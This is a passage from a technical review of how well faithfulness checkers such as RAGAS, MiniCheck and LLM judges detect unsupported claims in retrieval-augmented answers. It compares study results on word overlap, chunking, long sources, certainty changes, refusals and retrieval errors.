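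When errors are rare, false alarms are a checker's main problem. Across the whole RAGTruth test set, 8% of claims are unsupported. If the Yelp texts had the same share, GPT-4-turbo would flag 13% of their claims and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 24%. About half of GPT-4-turbo's flags would be right, but only about a quarter of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's, even though their balanced accuracies differ by 3 points. A checker's average over all types of text is therefore a poor guide for a company whose data is mostly in tables or product records.

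### Why the studies reach such different results

The RAGAS results from ragR (93%), Levy and colleagues (0.83) and FaithBench (62%) could all be accurate, because they are different measures taken on very different samples with different judge models.

A checker's measured accuracy depends on which answers it is tested on. Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, 900 easy to judge and 100 hard, and a checker is right on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Its accuracy would be about 91% on a random sample, but 55% on a benchmark made only from the hard answers.

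FaithBench is close to the second kind. If five yes-or-no detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such summaries can't exceed 80%. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries. FaithBench is useful for comparing detectors on difficult cases, but a developer can't use the 62% figure to predict how often RAGAS will be right in a product.

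Besides having people score 50 answers, Levy and colleagues had two language models compare 123 pairs of answers from 12 versions of their system, deliberately favouring pairs with almost equal RAGAS scores. The models called 79% of these comparisons ties, and the resulting ranking of the 12 versions had a correlation of −0.36 with the RAGAS ranking. With only 12 versions, this correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero. As with WikiEval, RAGAS's success at telling good answers from bad ones doesn't mean it can separate two good systems.

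ragR tested 383 statements, compared with Levy and colleagues' 50 answers, but only about 25 of ragR's statements were unsupported, and only those can be used to estimate the detection rate. Errors were scarce because all of ragR's questions had answers in the source texts and the system mostly worked. Levy and colleagues' answers were more varied. The experts' average scores were between 0.70 and 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, which gave RAGAS clear differences to detect. A wide spread also tends to raise a correlation.

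In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied a public question-answering system run by the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators rated 100 of its answers for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and a language model, Qwen3-32B, rated them on the same scale. The annotators' average was 4.78 and the model's was 4.82. On average, the model's rating was within 0.18 points of the human one.

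A judge that gave every answer a 5 without reading it would have an average error of 0.22 points, because the human ratings average 4.78 and none can be above 5. The model read the answers, and its average error was only 0.04 points lower. This is a ceiling effect, in which almost every rating is at the top of the scale and there is hardly any variation for a judge to predict.

The annotators' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.01. A value this close to zero means that their few lower ratings mostly fell on different answers, or that some annotators were stricter than others throughout. Hussain and Nielbo instead attribute it to the ceiling, arguing that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero if nearly all the ratings were the same. That isn't quite right, because exact agreement would give an alpha of 1 as long as the ratings varied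 at all.

The model's ratings nevertheless had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating, which suggests that they reflect real differences between the answers. The correlation is surprisingly high given how little the annotators agreed. One possible explanation is that some annotators were stricter than others, which would lower alpha without changing the order of the averaged ratings. For answer relevance, where the human ratings varied more, alpha was 0.50 and the correlation was 0.78.

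The Danish study supports the conclusion that the encyclopedia's answers are usually faithful, but its sample contained too few bad answers to show how well the judge would detect them. A validation study needs enough unsupported claims to measure detection and enough ordinary supported ones to measure false alarms.

### Error rates by answer type

The table covers three of the checkers that Godbole and Jia tested. Each cell gives the detection rate and then the false-alarm rate, both in per cent. WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences written by people, is included with the short factual answers as the nearest match.

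| Answer type | Dataset | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck (Flan-T5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual | FactCheck-GPT | 85.5 / 25.6 | 90.7 / 35.3 | 87.4 / 37.6 |
| Short factual | WiCE | 74.4 / 14.8 | 86.3 / 15.7 | 90.2 / 48.7 |
| Multi-hop | REVEAL | 83.9 / 7.5 | 85.0 / 6.0 | 85.4 / 10.6 |
| Long-form | LFQA | 72.8 / 6.9 | 78.6 / 8.2 | 77.6 / 12.7 |
| Long-form | ClaimVerify | 53.3 / 7.1 | 64.0 / 9.9 | 64.0 / 12.2 |
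| Long-form | ExpertQA | 53.1 / 31.5 | 66.8 / 46.8 | 67.8 / 50.3 |
| Long-form | RAGTruth, MS MARCO questions | 73.0 / 16.9 | 74.8 / 18.8 | 72.1 / 20.1 |
| News summary | AggreFact-CNN | 28.8 / 2.2 | 30.5 / 6.0 | 40.7 / 10.0 |
| News summary | AggreFact-XSum | 78.6 / 27.7 | 74.7 / 28.4 | 63.4 / 26.6 |
| News summary | RAGTruth, CNN and Daily Mail | 64.7 / 4.7 | 63.1 / 6.5 | 63.1 / 12.2 |
| News summary | RAGTruth, recent news | 66.3 / 5.1 | 57.8 / 5.5 | 56.6 / 8.9 |
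| Dialogue summary | TofuEval-MediaSum | 40.7 / 3.7 | 52.5 / 8.4 | 55.1 / 18.3 |
| Dialogue summary | TofuEval-MeetingBank | 70.2 / 7.8 | 63.7 / 9.4 | 57.1 / 14.1 |
| Structured data | RAGTruth, Yelp | 76.9 / 7.4 | 82.4 / 19.2 | 90.9 / 50.5 |

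## How wording, length and reasoning lead checkers to wrong verdicts

Different checkers tend to make the same mistakes. They miss errors in claims that copy most of their words from the source, and they reject supported claims when the evidence is spread over a long document. Most tests of these weaknesses used judges released in 2024, so it is often unclear whether the strongest judges of 2026 still have them.

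### Shared words

A claim can share nearly all its words with the source without being supported by it, and supported claims can share almost none. Godbole and Jia measured overlap as the share of a claim's pairs of adjacent words that also appear in the source. "All galleries are accessible by wheelchair" has five such pairs. Four appear in the museum's text, which has "most" instead of "all", so this false claim has an overlap of 80%. "Wheelchair users can visit the majority of galleries" is supported, but none of its seven pairs appears in the text.

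The claims from each kind of task were divided into five groups by their overlap with the source, measured in shared word pairs. In summaries and long-form answers, the checkers detected only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. All the checkers were also more likely to reject a supported claim if its overlap was low. A RAG system that explains things in its own words can therefore score lower than one that copies, even if it is just as faithful.

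In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as word overlap. Six metrics, including MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini, all did best on the summaries that the classifier labeled correctly with high confidence, and much worse on those it got wrong.

Neither result proves that checkers rely on shared words. An unsupported claim that copies most of a sentence often contains one small error, which a careful reader might miss too. Human annotators probably also mislabeled some of the summaries that the classifier got wrong. A better test changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

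### Edits that keep the meaning

For this test, Ramprasad and Wallace paired each summary that contained an error with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword the summaries without changing the facts. A good metric should give the corrected version a higher score, and its scores should hardly change when only the wording does.

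GPT-4o-mini came closest to this. SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and another trained checker, UniEval, reacted too strongly to harmless edits, and some metrics changed more after a rewording than after a real correction. MiniCheck often gave lower scores when a negation was reworded without changing the meaning. In one example, an author "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day, and the reworded version said the author "did not realize" that it was not on that day.

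Adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary raised the scores of most of the metrics, often by as much as correcting the error did. Some increase is unavoidable for a metric that reports the share of supported claims, because one more supported claim would take the museum answer from 3/5 to 4/6 with both errors still in it. But MiniCheck is supposed to reject a claim if any part of it is unsupported, so an extra true sentence shouldn't help. Even ending a summary with the phrase "the document discusses", which contains no facts, raised the scores of MiniCheck and the three other trained checkers by an average of 0.1 to 0.15.

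GPT-4 may have introduced a few real errors while rewording, though the researchers think this was rare. GPT-4o-mini's steady verdicts suggest that rewording affects LLM judges less than it affects small checkers, but there seems to be no comparable test of 2026 judges on faithfulness. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a way to run one. It paraphrases a response and checks that the judge's score stays the same, then rewrites the response to break the scoring criteria and checks that the verdict changes.

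### Long sources read in pieces

Some checkers can't read a long source in one go. MiniCheck's Flan-T5 version splits it into chunks and accepts a claim if any one chunk supports it, so it can reject a claim whose support lies in two chunks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, give an example based on the rules of a subscription service:

1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for the promotional extension.
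2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

The claim is that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension of the free trial. It follows from sentences 1, 2 and 4. Suppose a checker reads two sentences at a time, with each chunk overlapping the next by one sentence:

| Text the checker reads | Missing information | Verdict |
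|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1 and 2 | How long the extension lasts | Unsupported |
| Sentences 2 and 3 | Whether there is an extension at all | Unsupported |
| Sentences 3 and 4 | Who is eligible | Unsupported |
| All four | None | Supported |

The overlap doesn't help, because sentences 1 and 4 are never in the same chunk.

Godbole and Jia measured the loss with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can normally read a long document whole. They forced it to read 500-token pieces (the paper sometimes gives the size as 500 words) and compared the verdicts. These are the results for sources long enough to need splitting:

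| Dataset | Supported claims accepted, whole text | Same, in pieces | Unsupported claims detected, whole text | Same, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences) | 84.4% | 63.3% | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| RAGTruth, Yelp | 80.9% | 71.5% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 90.6% | 82.0% | 63.7% | 69.6% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 92.3% | 83.0% | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| RAGTruth, MS MARCO questions | 86.0% | 84.8% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
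| ClaimVerify (AI search engines) | 90.3% | 89.9% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

The checker went from rejecting about one in six supported claims on WiCE to rejecting more than one in three. The rate hardly changed on the two sets of answers to search queries, presumably because one passage usually contains everything a claim needs. The checker caught more unsupported claims on most of the datasets, but a checker that rejects more claims will do that even if its judgement is no better.

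Scattered evidence seems to be the cause. When splitting separated the word pairs that a claim shared with its source, the verdict changed from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change always occurred less than 5% of the time.

To reduce errors, Yu and colleagues' detector checks each claim against overlapping chunks, then has the judge, GPT-4o mini, reread the claim with the full text. The second reading helped mainly by finding more errors. The share of unfaithful answers the detector caught rose from 65.5% to 71.8% on one test set and from 88.1% to 92.0% on another. The share of its flags that were correct fell slightly, from 85.1% to 84.5% and from 81.1% to 78.1%. That share should have risen if the second reading had cleared many supported claims that were wrongly flagged.

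Larger chunks reduced false alarms. With 15 sentences per chunk, 64% to 68% of the flags were right, compared with 77% to 78% for chunks of 25 or 35 sentences. Leading 2026 judges can read far more text than a RAG system usually retrieves, so they should make this kind of error only when the surrounding software splits the text.

### Long sources read whole

A judge that reads the whole source can still miss the relevant sentence. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 human-labelled answers, partly to test this. Its longest source has 94,000 characters, compared with about 2,800 for the longest in RAGTruth's question-answering examples.

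They report F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. An answer counts as unfaithful if any sentence in it is. SelfCheckGPT, one of the methods they tested, generates several more answers to the same question and looks for disagreement.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
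| Same judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Same judge with an optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

Every detector scored 0.09 to 0.23 lower on the longest sources than on the shortest. For most, nearly all of the drop came above 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. A RAG system can easily reach that length with five retrieved passages.

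Some of the loss may have other causes. F1 falls when unfaithful answers become rarer, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 30% of faithful ones, which is close to the plain judge's overall performance on TRIVIA+. Its F1 is 0.68 if 35% of answers are unfaithful, but 0.53 if 20% are. Human labels may also be less reliable for long sources, since individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time.

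These explanations are probably incomplete. The plain judge and the fine-tuned model had almost the same F1 on short sources, but on long ones the judge's F1 fell by 0.09 and the fine-tuned model's by 0.22. The test didn't include RAGAS or MiniCheck, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. There seems to be no similar breakdown by length for 2026 judges.

Chen and colleagues also compared natural errors with artificial ones. In HaluEval, an older test set, GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request. The errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ are ones that models made while trying to answer properly. The balanced accuracies below follow from the paper's other figures:

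| Detector | Measure | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Balanced accuracy | 99.6% | 81% | 74% |
| LLM judge | F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| LLM judge | Balanced accuracy | 82% | 83% | 77% |

The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on artificial errors, probably because it had learned to recognise how GPT-3.5 writes a deliberately wrong answer, a skill that is of little use on natural errors. The judge's F1 also fell from HaluEval to RAGTruth, because about half of the HaluEval answers are wrong, compared with fewer than a fifth of the RAGTruth ones. Its balanced accuracy didn't fall. Artificial errors can therefore make a trained checker look much better than it is, while a prompted judge seems less affected.

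### Changes of certainty

Language models often change how certain a statement sounds when they rewrite it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and the task, 12.5% to 75% of the rewritten sentences differed in certainty from the original. Most of the models made statements more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. In one case, a report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause. RAG systems restate passages in much the same way, so they probably make this error often too.

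Overstatement is easy to miss because changing "may" to "will" or "most" to "all" leaves nearly every other word in place. (*RIGOURATE* (2026) reports that overstated scientific claims use more words such as "guaranteed" and "completely".) Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can treat a cautious statement and a firmer one on the same topic as equivalent, but they don't say how often.

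A judge can detect a difference in certainty if the prompt asks about it. Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini decide which of two texts expressed more certainty. Its verdicts correlated with the human consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average annotator. The annotators agreed with each other only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25), so many of these cases have no clear right answer.

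RAGAS prompts its judge only to decide whether the text supports a statement. No one seems to have published how often RAGAS, MiniCheck or a 2026 judge with an ordinary faithfulness prompt catches a change of certainty. Until someone does, it would be sensible to add an instruction about certainty to the judge's prompt for medical or legal answers, and to check that the splitter keeps words like "may".

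### Negation and numbers

*Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system* (Mehta, Ojo and Curry, 2026) tested metrics on answers that a small language model had altered in eight ways. Some changes, such as a switch to the passive voice, should keep the meaning, while others, such as replacing 100 with 101, change it. The researchers selected 500 altered answers and checked by hand which still matched the original.

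The paper reports AUC, the probability that a metric scores an answer with its meaning intact higher than one with its meaning changed. Random scoring would get 0.5. Faithfulness, the metric RAGAS introduced, scored 0.854 on numbers, much better than metrics based on word overlap or similarity. On negation it scored only 0.542, barely better than chance, though the paper calls this relatively good because some similarity metrics scored below 0.4.

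The negation result is surprisingly poor for a method that asks a language model about each statement. The many short answers may partly explain it, because an answer with one statement can score only 0 or 1, and frequent ties pull AUC towards 0.5. There are also only about 60 answers for each kind of change. The result is a good reason to test negation separately, but it doesn't show that the strongest 2026 judges can't handle negation.

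Numbers can also be wrong in ways that are harder to spot than a changed digit. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the source reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew. The model's answer has "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers appear in the source, so to catch the error a checker has to compare what each one counts.

The original RAGTruth annotators missed this error and many like it. When Yu and colleagues re-examined the test answers, they marked 3,540 more stretches of text as unfaithful. About a quarter of these involved numbers or logic, and another 18% presented an inference as a fact. Tests that use the original labels may therefore count some correct verdicts as false alarms, which could explain part of the high false-alarm rates on MS MARCO questions.

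Contradictions are harder to identify than unfaithful answers in general. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, Yu and colleagues' detector flagged 92% of unfaithful answers but correctly labelled only 41% of the contradictions. This makes no difference to RAGAS, but it could matter a great deal for DeepEval's default score, which depends on contradictions alone.

### Tables and records

The Yelp records in RAGTruth are the closest available test of how checkers handle tables. The records share few word pairs with ordinary sentences, so a checker that depends on overlap should reject too many supported claims. People judged 3.5% of the claims in GPT-4's texts about these records unsupported. Godbole and Jia found that MiniCheck's Flan-T5 version flagged 57.7% of all the claims in these texts, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 9.9%, and GPT-4-turbo 1.5%.

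LLM judges seem to handle such records well. Yu and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.927 on the Yelp part of RAGTruth, against 0.806 on questions and 0.740 on summaries. However, errors are also more common in the Yelp texts, which raises F1.

A real table is harder, because the checker has to match a value with both its row and its column. Suppose a museum's price table has rows for adults and students and columns for weekdays and weekends. If the answer gives the weekend student price as the weekday one, it is wrong, even though the number and the words "student" and "weekday" all appear in the source. There seems to be no published test of RAGAS, MiniCheck or 2026 judges on errors of this kind.

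### Passages that conflict

When an old page and a newer one give different opening times, MiniCheck's rule accepts both. Yu and colleagues' detector applies the opposite rule when combining verdicts from different chunks, so a contradiction in one chunk outweighs support in another. It would therefore reject both times, unless the judge reversed its verdict on rereading the full text. Neither rule accounts for which page is newer.

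The researchers say that their detector flags too many faithful answers when the retrieved passages conflict, repeat each other or differ in small details of wording, but they don't measure how often. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a stronger judge, GLM-4.7, raised the share of unfaithful answers detected from 92.0% to 99.2% on the larger test set, but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 78.1% to 66.3%. These totals don't show how many false alarms came from conflicting passages, and no test seems to isolate these false alarms for 2026 judges.

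The retrieved text can also conflict with what the judge learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles with altered facts, together with one summary that matched the altered article and another that was true but contradicted it. The judge scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were unaltered. The average gap between its two scores was also much smaller for the altered articles, so a fixed pass mark would separate supported from unsupported summaries less reliably.

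## Scoring answers when the retrieved text is incomplete or wrong

A retriever sometimes returns an outdated page or text that covers only part of the question. A faithfulness score can then be high for a bad answer and low for a good one. Suppose the museum's text still gives the old opening time of 10:00 and has no information about parking.

| Question | Answer | RAGAS faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
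| What does parking cost? | The documents don't give a parking price. | 0, 1 or no score |
| What do students pay, and what does parking cost? | Students pay 8 euros. The documents don't give a parking price. | 0.5 or 1 |
| What do students pay, and what does parking cost? | Students pay 8 euros, and parking costs 5 euros. | 0.5 |
| When does the museum open? | The museum opens at 10:00. | 1 |

It is right to decline the parking question and to give only the student price for the double question, but either response can lose marks, depending on how the judge treats the sentence about the missing price. A good answer about the opening time would have given the page's date, if the text included one.

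The answer with the unsupported parking price scores 0.5 even if parking really does cost 5 euros, and researchers disagree about whether such a claim should count as an error. *ERA* (2026), which trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, ranks the true answer above "I don't know" when retrieval fails but the model can answer correctly without it. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, counts any claim beyond the supplied material as an error, even a true one. His examples include immigration advice, where a figure from the model's training may be out of date. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports one accuracy score for questions where only the text has the right answer and another for questions where only the model does. Faithfulness gives no credit for correct claims that the retrieved text doesn't support, so it suits products like immigration advice tools better than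 a general assistant.

### Refusals

Small differences in wording can decide whether RAGAS scores a refusal 0 or 1. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, published the intermediate steps for two replies that began "NO ANSWER FOUND". For one reply, the model wrote statements about the question itself, and the judge rejected all of them, so the reply scored 0. For the other, the model wrote that the text gave no answer about a certain bandwidth. The judge agreed, so that reply scored 1.

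A system that often declines to answer can look unfaithful. In *MTRACE* (2025), a question-answering system for French and English texts correctly declined all ten questions that had no answer, but those refusals had an average faithfulness score of 0.10. Leaving them out would raise the system's average from 0.35 over all 50 questions to 0.42.

Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MTRAG*, a benchmark of conversations with a RAG system, handle refusals with a separate rule. A judge first decides whether the reply amounts to "I don't know", which it gets right more than 97% of the time. The faithfulness score then depends on whether the documents contain at least a partial answer:

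| | System answers | System declines |
|---|---|---|
| Documents contain an answer | RAGAS score | 0 |
| Documents contain no answer | 0 | 1 |

In the earlier example of eight answers at 0.9 and two refusals, the average under this rule is 0.82 if the system could have answered one of the two questions it declined. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a later benchmark, uses the same rule.

The choice of rule can change the results considerably. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a competition entry whose combined score for faithfulness and answer quality rose by 8 points, to 0.56, when scored without the rule.

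### Mohammadi's pilot on partly covered questions

A single score for a whole answer can't show whether a model answered the parts of a question that the retrieved text covers and refrained from answering the rest. Mohammadi's November 2026 pilot therefore scores each part separately. He wrote five questions with three parts each. One asks whether an applicant must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the applicant's family is covered.

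Each question came with six versions of the reference material, each covering one, two or all three parts of the question. That gave 30 cases, with 50 parts covered and 40 uncovered. Some versions made it tempting to draw a wrong conclusion. For example, one stated that the applicant must pay the surcharge and that dependants have the same entitlement, but didn't say what the surcharge pays for. The answer "Healthcare is free for all of you" would be unsupported by that text.

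Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered every case five times. They did so first with the material alone and then with one added sentence, which told them to use only the material and to say when it didn't cover something. Haiku also acted as the judge:

| | Haiku | Haiku, with the instruction | Llama | Llama, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts given an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
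| Covered parts answered with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

With the instruction, the models almost stopped filling gaps, though it made Llama skip some parts it could have answered. Most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, the material might give 6.5 as the English score that "most programmes require", and the answer would drop "most" and present 6.5 as the score needed.

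Mohammadi also ran RAGAS, with Haiku as its model, on 20 answers from earlier rounds that he had labelled by hand. He treated a score below 1 as flagging an unsupported claim. RAGAS matched his labels on 15 answers, and his own judge matched them on 19. But RAGAS scored all 20 answers below 1, including the five he considered clean, so it did no better than a rule that flags every answer, which has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Lowering the pass mark would not have separated the clean answers from the rest either.

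RAGAS counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Mohammadi says this isn't a flaw, because RAGAS measures whether an answer stays within its text, but that doesn't justify the verdict on the arithmetic. A sum that follows from the supplied figures is supported under the usual definition of entailment, so rejecting it is an error. Advice such as "check with the university" makes no claim about the world, so a better splitter would leave it out. The sentence about missing information needs its own rule, because it describes the supplied text rather than the subject of the question.

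### Agreement by round, and a change of judge

Mohammadi labelled three random samples of ten answers, or 30 parts each, without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| Round | Parts on which he and the judge agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3, with Haiku as judge | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| 3, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Round 1 had no separate verdict for a covered part answered correctly but with an unsupported addition. Mohammadi introduced one before round 2, and his agreement with the judge fell sharply. It was easy for both to identify whether a part had been answered, but hard to identify whether the answer had slightly overstated the material. Of the 12 disagreements in round 2, Mohammadi attributed five to his own mistakes and three to the judge, and considered four borderline.

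Replacing the judge also removed the difference between the two models. With Haiku as the judge and no added instruction, Haiku handled 54% of parts correctly and Llama 44%, a gap with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 19 points. When Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, the figures were 30% and 32%, with an interval of −11 to 8 points.

Sonnet found unsupported additions in 56% of the covered parts of Haiku's answers and 41% of Llama's, compared with 25% and 26% when Haiku was the judge. The larger rise for Haiku's answers could mean that Haiku had graded itself leniently, but the two models also write differently, and the data can't separate these explanations.

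The pilot has only 30 cases. One person wrote them all, set the scoring rules and supplied the hand labels, and both judges come from Anthropic. The comparison with RAGAS includes only five clean answers. All five were flagged, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 48% to 100%.

### Correct answers without support

The telecom study shows what happens when a model knows the subject but receives the wrong text. Roychowdhury and colleagues, at Ericsson, used 715 questions about mobile-network standards and gave the model only the top-ranked passage. They compared Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on telecom questions. Factual correctness here measures how well the statements in an answer match those in an expert's answer:

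| Passage | Model | RAGAS faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Right | Fine-tuned version | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Wrong | Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Fine-tuned version | 0.58 | 0.36 |

When the retrieved passage was wrong, the fine-tuned model answered correctly more often but less faithfully. The researchers report that correct answers in these cases had lower faithfulness scores, and infer that the model was using its own knowledge. The metric should score such answers lower, but the researchers would have preferred the system to give no answer.

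Frontier models showed a similar pattern in 2026. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, describe their entry to a competition in which systems answered scientific questions from ten supplied papers. Two of their systems used Gemma-4-31B with selected excerpts. GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking read the full text of all ten papers. The organisers compared the answers with hidden reference answers, and Michaels and Johnson ran RAGAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

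| System | Word overlap with the reference | Key points covered | RAGAS faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma with excerpts | 0.132 | 0.210 | 0.741 |
| Gemma with filtered excerpts and corrected citations | 0.126 | 0.152 | 0.784 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.188 | 0.308 | 0.559 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.169 | 0.443 | 0.553 |

Michaels and Johnson conclude that the frontier models identified the right papers but wrote their answers mainly from what they had learned in training. They checked some answers by hand, and the explanation is plausible. But the judge had to search ten papers for support, and judges tend to miss evidence in long sources. It may have rejected claims that the papers do support, especially claims that draw on several papers. The test used 47 questions and one judge that nobody had checked against human labels. If the models did rely on memory, a stricter prompt might correct much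 of it, since a single sentence worked well in Mohammadi's pilot.

RAGAS can also miss answers that come from the model's own knowledge. In the University of Hong Kong doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) ran it on 400 answers that experts had confirmed as unfaithful. With a pass mark of 0.7, RAGAS flagged 36.8% of them. In 38% of the missed cases, the answer came from the model's own knowledge instead of the retrieved text. The pass mark probably explains some of the misses, because an answer with one unsupported claim out of four scores 0.75 and passes.

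### Faithful answers based on the wrong text

The opposite problem is harder to notice, because the score stays high. Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026), in *Automated Call for Action*, built a system that drafts reports on pollution incidents at two Dutch coke plants. Each plant has its own permit conditions, written in similar language, and the retriever often returned conditions for the wrong plant. The researchers tested four versions of the retriever on 74 incidents:

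| Retriever | Reports citing the wrong plant's conditions | RAGAS faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-based search, three conditions | 29.7% | 0.806 |
| Meaning and keyword search, eight conditions | 58.1% | 0.816 |
| Same, with the results re-ranked | 47.3% | 0.791 |
| Same, with the other plant's conditions moved to the bottom | 0% | 0.827 |

The faithfulness score was nearly the same for a system that made a particular mistake in more than half of its reports and one that never made it. When the researchers rescored the last version's reports, they got 0.800, so the differences between versions are within the scoring noise.

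They found the errors by labelling each condition with the plant it applied to and checking the citations against the labels. A similar check on dates could catch the museum's old opening time. Because the filter and the check relied on the same labels, the 0% result shows that the filter worked, but not that the system always found the right conditions.

### Whether faithfulness should fall when retrieval gets worse

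Guo argues that RAGAS faithfulness has a more basic fault, because it is meant to measure the answering model but also responds to the retriever. He or she need not be right about the cause for the numbers to matter. The test used 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of search-engine queries, and varied both parts of the system. To degrade retrieval, Guo replaced the top-ranked document. To degrade the answers, Guo replaced GPT-4o with the smaller Llama 3 8B. Another tool, ARES, scored how relevant the retrieved text was to the question:

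| Retrieval | Answering model | RAGAS faithfulness | ARES context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Good | Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Degraded | GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Degraded | Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Faithfulness scores fell by 17 percentage points with worse retrieval and by 14 with the weaker model. The thesis gives these falls as 19.3 and 15.9 percentage points, but those figures are relative falls in percent.

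A fall of this kind mostly follows from the definition of faithfulness, since replacing the retrieved text can change the score even if the answer stays the same. If GPT-4o gives the right answer from memory without the supporting document, the answer is no longer faithful and should score lower. If it declines to answer and RAGAS gives the refusal 0, the lower score is a scoring fault. The average would fall from 0.88 to about 0.70 if a fifth of the answers dropped to 0 for either reason. The published averages don't show which reason was more common.

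Guo is right that the score doesn't show which part of the system needs fixing. Good retrieval with the weaker model scored 0.74, and degraded retrieval with the stronger model scored 0.71. Those two scores alone don't distinguish the cases, but context relevance does, at 0.89 for good retrieval and 0.59 for degraded retrieval.

In a small experiment, Guo gave practitioners a report on a system with two planted faults, one in retrieval and one in the answers. Nine of the 11 who saw separate scores for each stage found both faults, compared with three of the 11 who saw scores such as RAGAS.

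### A scoring procedure

Before scoring any answers, evaluators should label whether the retrieved text contains enough to answer each question, or each part of it. A person or a judge model has to read the text to decide. The same information often appears in more than one document, so the common shortcut of calling the text insufficient whenever the document marked as correct in the test set is missing can mislabel questions.

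Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested the shortcut with four retrievers on 858 questions from conversations. Their main judge found that 68% of the texts the shortcut labelled insufficient really were insufficient with the weakest retriever, but only 10% with the strongest. These figures exclude partly sufficient texts. A different model, which checked a sample without seeing the labels, put the last figure at 21%. The shortcut would therefore reward many refusals of questions that the system could have answered.

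Kochergin and Konovalov also recommend testing the judge on text retrieved for a different question, which it should almost always label insufficient. Their two larger judges wrongly labeled such text sufficient in 0% and 4% of cases, and four smaller ones in 7% to 31%.

Next, count refusals separately. The judge prompt in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) does this by asking only whether a reply is a refusal. Combining refusals with faithfulness in one number can hide large differences between systems, as this invented comparison shows. Both systems receive 100 questions, and the text is sufficient for 80 of them:

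| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered when the text was sufficient | 72 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Faithfulness of those answers | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Declined when the text was insufficient | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
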